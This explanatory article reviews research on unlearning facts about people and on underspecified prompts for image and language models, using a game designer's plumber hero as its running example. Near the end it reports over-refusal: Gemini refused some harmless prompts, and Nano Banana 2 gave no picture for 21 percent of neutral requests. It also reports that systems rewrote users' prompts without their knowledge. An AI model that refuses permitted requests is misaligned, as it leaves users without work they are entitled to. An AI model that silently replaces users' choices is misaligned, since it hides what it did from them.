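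They then applied three unlearning methods to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using questions it had originally answered correctly. After NPO, the method that best suppressed direct recall, the model still answered 64.9 percent of the questions about forgotten people. In 92.2 percent of cases, its written reasoning named the person it was supposed to have forgotten.

Maharjan and Liu conclude that current methods remove the response to a name but leave the facts. Their results for NPO support this, but the other two methods barely reduced direct recall in Qwen, from a score of 0.311 to 0.272 and 0.282. The edits were also imprecise, lowering accuracy on a comparison set from 100 percent to between 74 and 77 percent. In Llama 3 8B, the methods removed more, but accuracy on the comparison set fell to about half or less.

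How much this matters depends on the reason for the request. Arve Hjalmar Holmen complained that ChatGPT answered a question about his name with an invented murder, so blocking that response would remove most of the harm. Blocking would help much less if someone's private details could still appear in answers to questions that describe the person without naming them.

The Harry Potter books remain a common test case. *DUET* (2026) reports that gradient ascent removed Llama 3.2 3B's knowledge of the books, but also much of its general knowledge. The paper's own method, which uses 100 questions about the books instead of their full text, preserved general knowledge best and removed knowledge of the books more effectively than NPO did.

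Another approach prepares for removal before training begins. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model with a billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles. All the articles shared some neurons, and each had its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. The model tended to store facts found in only one article in that article's combination, and facts repeated elsewhere in the shared neurons.

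Switching off an article's combination removed most of the facts unique to it and kept those it shared with other articles. The resulting model closely matched one retrained without the article. Two standard unlearning methods damaged shared facts about as fast as they removed the unique ones.

This design can't be added to an existing model, and it removes sources instead of people. If a false claim about someone appears in 20 articles, switching off one of them leaves the claim in place. The developer would have to find all 20, including any that describe the person without naming them.

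## How to say what one means in a short prompt

Most people who use a generative model can change the prompt but can't erase a character such as Mario from the model. Suppose a game designer wants a new plumber hero who must not look like Mario, and types "videogame, plumber". Many characters would fit those words, but, as described earlier, the model tends to draw Mario.

This prompt is underspecified. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as leaving out essential requirements, which allows several valid but inconsistent results. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from ambiguity. The word "bat" is ambiguous, whereas "a rabbit near a cat" has only one meaning but leaves out the animals' colors, how close together they are and where they are sitting.

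Long prompts leave out details too. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) asked 76 people to describe photographs so that an image model could recreate them. Participants could see the photograph the whole time, and half of their first prompts were 74 words or longer. The generated images still matched the photographs more closely, on average, after participants answered an assistant's questions.

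### What fills the gaps

Image models fill gaps in a prompt with whatever was common in training. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,831 scenes based on recorded stereotypes. Each scene has a neutral prompt, such as "A person sprinting on a track field", one version that specifies the stereotype (here, a Black person) and one that specifies its opposite (a White person). Given the neutral prompts, the image model Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52 percent of pictures and the opposite in 5 percent.

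The researchers kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image already leaned toward the stereotype, about two in five of the candidates, so the 52 percent is not a general rate. But other models leaned similarly in the same scenes. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is the most stereotypical, GPT Image 2 averaged 3.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.2.

Language models also have to infer what a prompt leaves out. A developer who builds a travel adviser may ask for friendly, personal recommendations but forget to ask for visa reminders. Yang and colleagues listed 60 requirements of this kind for three tasks, wrote prompts that each stated only some of them, and checked whether the answers met the others. In 41.1 percent of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The share was 70.7 percent for formatting but only 22.9 percent for requirements that apply in particular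 situations, such as warning travelers about the weather.

A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop doing so after an update. When the prompt didn't ask for answers that readers could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely to write them than the May version. Across several updates, performance on unstated requirements was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20 percent as performance on stated ones.

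Stating every requirement can also cause errors. In tests by Yang and colleagues, accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19 percent as the prompts grew from one requirement to 19. They got better results from a program that searched for the requirements worth stating, which also made the prompts 43 percent shorter. For the game designer, this means using the prompt to state what the model would otherwise get wrong. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle longer lists better.

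### One request, six ways to ask

Say the designer's hero is Odile Brandt, an old woman in a yellow raincoat. The table shows six ways to ask for her. The prompts are made up, but experiments have tested most of these approaches.

| Approach | What the designer types | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name alone | "Odile Brandt" | The model has never seen her and invents a stranger |
| Name with qualifications | "Mario, but an old woman in a yellow raincoat" | Mario's cap, mustache or colors stay |
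| Description without a name | "An old woman in a yellow raincoat mends a pipe, pixel art" | The model's defaults fill whatever is missing |
| Negative prompt | "videogame, plumber", with "Mario" as the negative prompt | The model may not accept one, and the designer must know whom to exclude |
| Prompt rewriting | "videogame, plumber", which a language model expands | The language model may add a red cap and a mustache |
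| Clarifying question | "videogame, plumber", then an answer to "An existing character or a new one?" | Answering takes time, and the system may ask about something trivial |

For this request, the name "Mario" brings far too much, and "Odile Brandt" brings at most a guess about her age and nationality.

A qualification in a prompt can fail to override the associations of the name it qualifies. Dai and colleagues show how often this can happen, although they tested stereotypes and not characters. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still drew a man in every picture for "a woman mover". In scenes where all three pictures from neutral prompts had shown the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97 percent of the time. Requests for the opposite succeeded only 54 percent of the time and produced the stereotype in another 31 percent of pictures. Stable Diffusion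 3 had the same weakness. Mario's red cap is probably at least as strong a default as a male mover.

A description that leaves out the name avoids this competition only if its details don't fit Mario. Making the description longer isn't enough, since 50 keywords about a character produced him about as often as his name did. "An old woman in a yellow raincoat" should work better than "a cheerful cartoon plumber in a colorful world of pipes", although it is shorter. For a male hero, "clean-shaven" would probably be safer than "no mustache", because captions mostly describe what a picture contains, so the word "mustache" usually appears with pictures that show one.

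### Keeping 50 characters out of the picture

He and colleagues tested whether prompt rewriting and negative prompts could stop Playground v2.5 from drawing the 50 characters they had used to study indirect anchors. They began with each character's name. GPT-4 rewrote the prompts using instructions adapted from those that users had extracted from OpenAI's DALL-E system. It had to describe a specific, different character with another color, hairstyle or defining feature.

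Some of the negative prompts also included ten keywords for the character, five chosen with the text encoder and five from LAION captions. The table gives the average number of characters detected over three runs.

| Negative prompt | Prompt is the character's name | Prompt is a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" and ten keywords | 23.3 | 7.0 |
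| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The character's name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting alone cut the detections by about half. A sample rewrite of "Mario" shows how it can fail. GPT-4 removed the name but described a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy mustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. Rewrites that still produced the character contained an average of 0.67 keywords from the character's top five in LAION, compared with 0.39 for rewrites that didn't.

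The negative prompt "copyrighted character" had no effect. Guidance can subtract only what a phrase contributes, and this phrase probably contributes little because few captions would describe Mario that way.

The character's own name worked much better against a rewrite than against itself. He and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the guidance formula suggests a reason. With a negative prompt, it becomes

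estimate = ε(negative) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(negative)]

If both prompts are "Mario", the bracket is zero and the estimate is just ε("Mario"), so the negative prompt cancels the guidance but the model still draws Mario. A rewritten prompt differs from the name, so the negative prompt can steer the image away from Mario. This fits the results for prompts that never contained the name, where adding it as a negative prompt cut detections from 21.0 to 10.3 for 60-word descriptions and from 19.7 to 12.3 for five LAION keywords, the closest of these tests to "videogame, plumber".

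Rewriting combined with the name and ten keywords also reduced detections on other models, from 33.0 to 1.7 for Stable Diffusion XL but only from 28.3 to 11.3 for the video model VideoFusion. The pictures still showed the general kind of thing requested, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey Mouse, but a designer with a particular woman in mind would need a closer match than that.

The best remedy requires the name of the character to avoid. The researchers supplied it in these tests, and the game designer could supply it by entering "Mario". Someone who has never heard of a character can't name it, so a service would have to detect the risk from the prompt.

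He and colleagues tried this by comparing prompts with a database of character descriptions. The search flagged 91 percent of 200 descriptions of characters and 4.4 percent of 200 ordinary prompts. Asking a language model, as described earlier, worked slightly better, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't identify the character. Either method would have less information to use with a two-word prompt.

If 100 of every 10,000 prompts led to a famous character, a service with these error rates would catch 91 of them but also flag about 430 harmless prompts. These false alarms matter little if the service only adds a negative prompt, but much more if it refuses the request.

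Efforts to reduce stereotypes have run into the same difficulty. Dai and colleagues tried rewriting neutral prompts and adjusting their embeddings. These methods improved a combined score for bias and prompt matching by up to 9.5 points when the researchers supplied the stereotype the prompt evoked, but by at most 2.9 points when software had to find the right stereotype in a list.

### When expansion has something to add

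A Russian speaker who asks for a *pravitel*, meaning a leader such as a king, may get a picture of a measuring stick. Many image systems translate prompts into English first, and "ruler" has both meanings.

Kaskov and colleagues tested this problem with 37 Russian terms that correspond to 17 English words. Given only the translated word, Playground 2.5 drew the wrong meaning in 50 percent of pictures. When a language model expanded the Russian prompt into a fuller description before translation, the share fell to 22 percent. For *pravitel*, it fell from 98 to 4 percent. But Playground never drew a table of figures for the Russian word that means one, with or without expansion, and expansion raised the share of wrong pictures for "fingernail" from 0 to 34 percent.

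The researchers also expanded the 171 ambiguous English words from their main study and gave the results to another model, PixArt Alpha. Human raters saw mixed meanings in 5.54 percent of pictures before expansion and 5.03 percent after. With 8,550 pictures in each group, that is about 44 fewer, which could be chance. The rate measured by an automatic judge fell much more, from 9.58 to 5.66 percent, but in a separate comparison, such judges' ratings of which pictures mixed meanings correlated only weakly with people's (0.37 at best).

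Expanding the prompts with a language model made the pictures easier to recognize. Raters found none of the word's listed meanings in 10.7 percent of the pictures, down from 29.7 percent. But expansion could also mix meanings. After it, 84 percent of the pictures for "cape" showed more than one meaning, perhaps because the language model put people in capes on rocky headlands.

In the Russian experiment, the original word had already made the meaning clear, so expansion could preserve it through translation, but an English word such as "bass" is ambiguous. In the paper's sample expansion, the language model chose the fish, so a user who wanted the guitar would get a clear picture of the wrong thing. This would count as a success in the English experiment, which measured whether meanings were mixed, not whether they were wrong. "Videogame, plumber" presents the same problem, since a language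 model can't infer from those words that the designer doesn't want Mario.

### When a question is worth asking

The designer has the missing information, and the system could simply ask for it. M R and colleagues treat this as a problem in decision theory, in which

value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result without asking

and the system is assumed to make the best picture it can in both cases. Suppose 70 percent of people who type "videogame, plumber" want Mario and the rest want somebody new. A picture is worth 1 if it shows the right kind of character and 0 if it doesn't. Without asking, the best policy is to draw Mario every time, for an average of 0.7. Asking "An existing character or a new one?" raises the average to 1, so the question is worth 0.3. A question about the color of the pipes might be worth 0.02. If each answer costs the user 0.05 in time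 and patience, only the question about the character is worth asking.

This arithmetic also shows when the most common reading is good enough. If 98 percent of users wanted Mario, asking about the character would be worth only 0.02, so the system should draw him without asking (leaving copyright aside). Users also don't want to answer questions about every minor detail. The results for language models support some guessing too, since models already meet many of the requirements that developers write into prompts.

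Guessing is harder to justify when it fails the same people every time. A default that suits 70 percent of users always fails the other 30 percent. Dai and colleagues show results from four image models, all of which drew a white couple for a wedding prompt that didn't mention race. One such picture may bother nobody, but millions of them leave other couples out.

A system can offer varied pictures to avoid both asking the user a question and repeating the same mistake. In the example, two pictures of Mario and two of new plumbers would let most users choose what they wanted. But a few pictures can cover only a few open choices. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations, so the system still has to judge which differences matter.

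Models can learn to ask good questions. M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to recover them by asking questions. Another model that could see the full description played the user. When allowed one question per hidden detail, Qwen3-8B recovered 27.7 percent of the details before training and 78.2 percent after. Without questions, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking rather than from better guessing.

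The trained assistant's questions also worked better than the untrained one's in the experiment with people. With the trained assistant, participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished about a minute and a half sooner, though the questions were about 21 words longer. Their pictures' similarity to the photograph rose by 0.016 on a scale that goes up to 1, compared with 0.009 for the untrained assistant.

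Those gains are small, and similarity to a photograph isn't the same as satisfaction. The participants had a fixed target in front of them, whereas a designer may not know whether Odile wears gloves until someone asks. The experiment compared two assistants that both asked questions, so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred to get a picture immediately.

Hahn and colleagues tested whether generated images match a user's intent better when an assistant asks questions first. Their assistants questioned a simulated user who could see a detailed description of the target, then passed everything they had learned to Google's Imagen 3. Across three sets of test images, the average match between the picture and the full description was 0.30 to 0.37 without questions and 0.66 to 0.96 with the best assistant. The paper claims that scores at least doubled, which is true for two of the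 sets, but on the third the best score was 1.8 times the baseline.

People also ranked one of the assistants' pictures first in around 80 percent of cases. Random choices would have given 75 percent, because each comparison included pictures from three assistants and only one from the system that asked nothing. That system also never received the extra details. The experiment shows that more information helps, but a user could have supplied that information in a longer prompt.

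Hahn and colleagues also surveyed 143 regular users of image generators. About 60 percent thought clarifying questions were likely or very likely to help them, and another 31 percent thought they could. The respondents had not tried the idea, but 83 percent said that revising prompts repeatedly frustrated them at least occasionally.

For an assistant, choosing when to ask may be harder than choosing what to ask. When M R and colleagues let their trained assistants decide when to stop, the assistants stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites research in which language models showed little uncertainty about underspecified sentences, which would give them little reason to ask for the missing details.

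### Changes the user doesn't see

Rewriting saves users from answering questions, but it can replace their choices with the system's. Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured the effect of rewriting in December 2023 and reported it in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024). They asked 1,893 people to recreate a target image in at least ten attempts with DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting by GPT-4. Participants didn't know that the system might change their prompts.

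People came closer to the target with DALL-E 3 than with DALL-E 2, but 58 percent of that improvement disappeared when GPT-4 rewrote their prompts behind the scenes. The researchers ran the DALL-E 2 prompts through DALL-E 3 and found that about half of the improvement came from the better model and the rest from people adapting their prompts to it. Hidden rewriting probably makes it harder to learn how to adapt a prompt, because users can't tell whether their own wording or GPT-4's changed the picture.

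The task was unfavorable to rewriting, since any detail GPT-4 added was likely to be wrong for the target. Someone who would be happy with any attractive picture may welcome the extra detail. On the other hand, the researchers could not fully switch off rewriting for the comparison group, so the 58 percent may understate the effect of rewriting.

Some changes to a prompt follow company policy rather than the user's wishes. The DALL-E instructions that He and colleagues used required GPT-4 to replace "Pope" with "religious figure" and "president" with "politician". GPT-4 also had to specify each person's gender and descent, giving every descent an equal chance while keeping its choices "grounded in reality". Users extracted these instructions by questioning the model, so the wording may differ from what OpenAI used.

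In February 2024, Google paused a Gemini app feature that generated pictures of people, about three weeks after adding it, because of a hidden adjustment of this kind. Critics, including Elon Musk, had complained about misleading depictions of historical figures (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Gizmodo (2024) reported examples such as Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with an apparent refusal to draw white people.

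In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explains that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning failed to account for requests that should clearly not show a range. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts.

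Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning involved rewriting prompts, so the episode is evidence about hidden adjustments in general. The aim was sound for a prompt like "someone walking a dog", which leaves the person's appearance open. A request for Vikings doesn't mention appearance either, but it implies a time and place that narrow the range of likely appearances, and Google's adjustment didn't account for that.

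Hidden instructions can also push images toward a stereotype. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examined image generators in which a language model interprets the prompt, following standing instructions to expand what the user wrote. These instructions added demographic assumptions to neutral prompts. Removing the instructions weakened the gender associations in the embeddings.

Some models are also still too cautious. In 2026, Dai and colleagues got no picture from Nano Banana 2 for 21 percent of their neutral requests, mostly ones about race, religion or profession.

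Automatic rewriting can still be useful. A rewrite that turned "videogame, plumber" into an old woman in a yellow raincoat would have saved the designer some work. The risk comes mainly from hiding the rewrite from the user. Hahn and colleagues built an interface that lists what the system assumes will be in the picture and lets the user change it. With a similar interface, the designer could see "red cap" and "bushy mustache" in the expanded prompt and delete them before the model drew anything.
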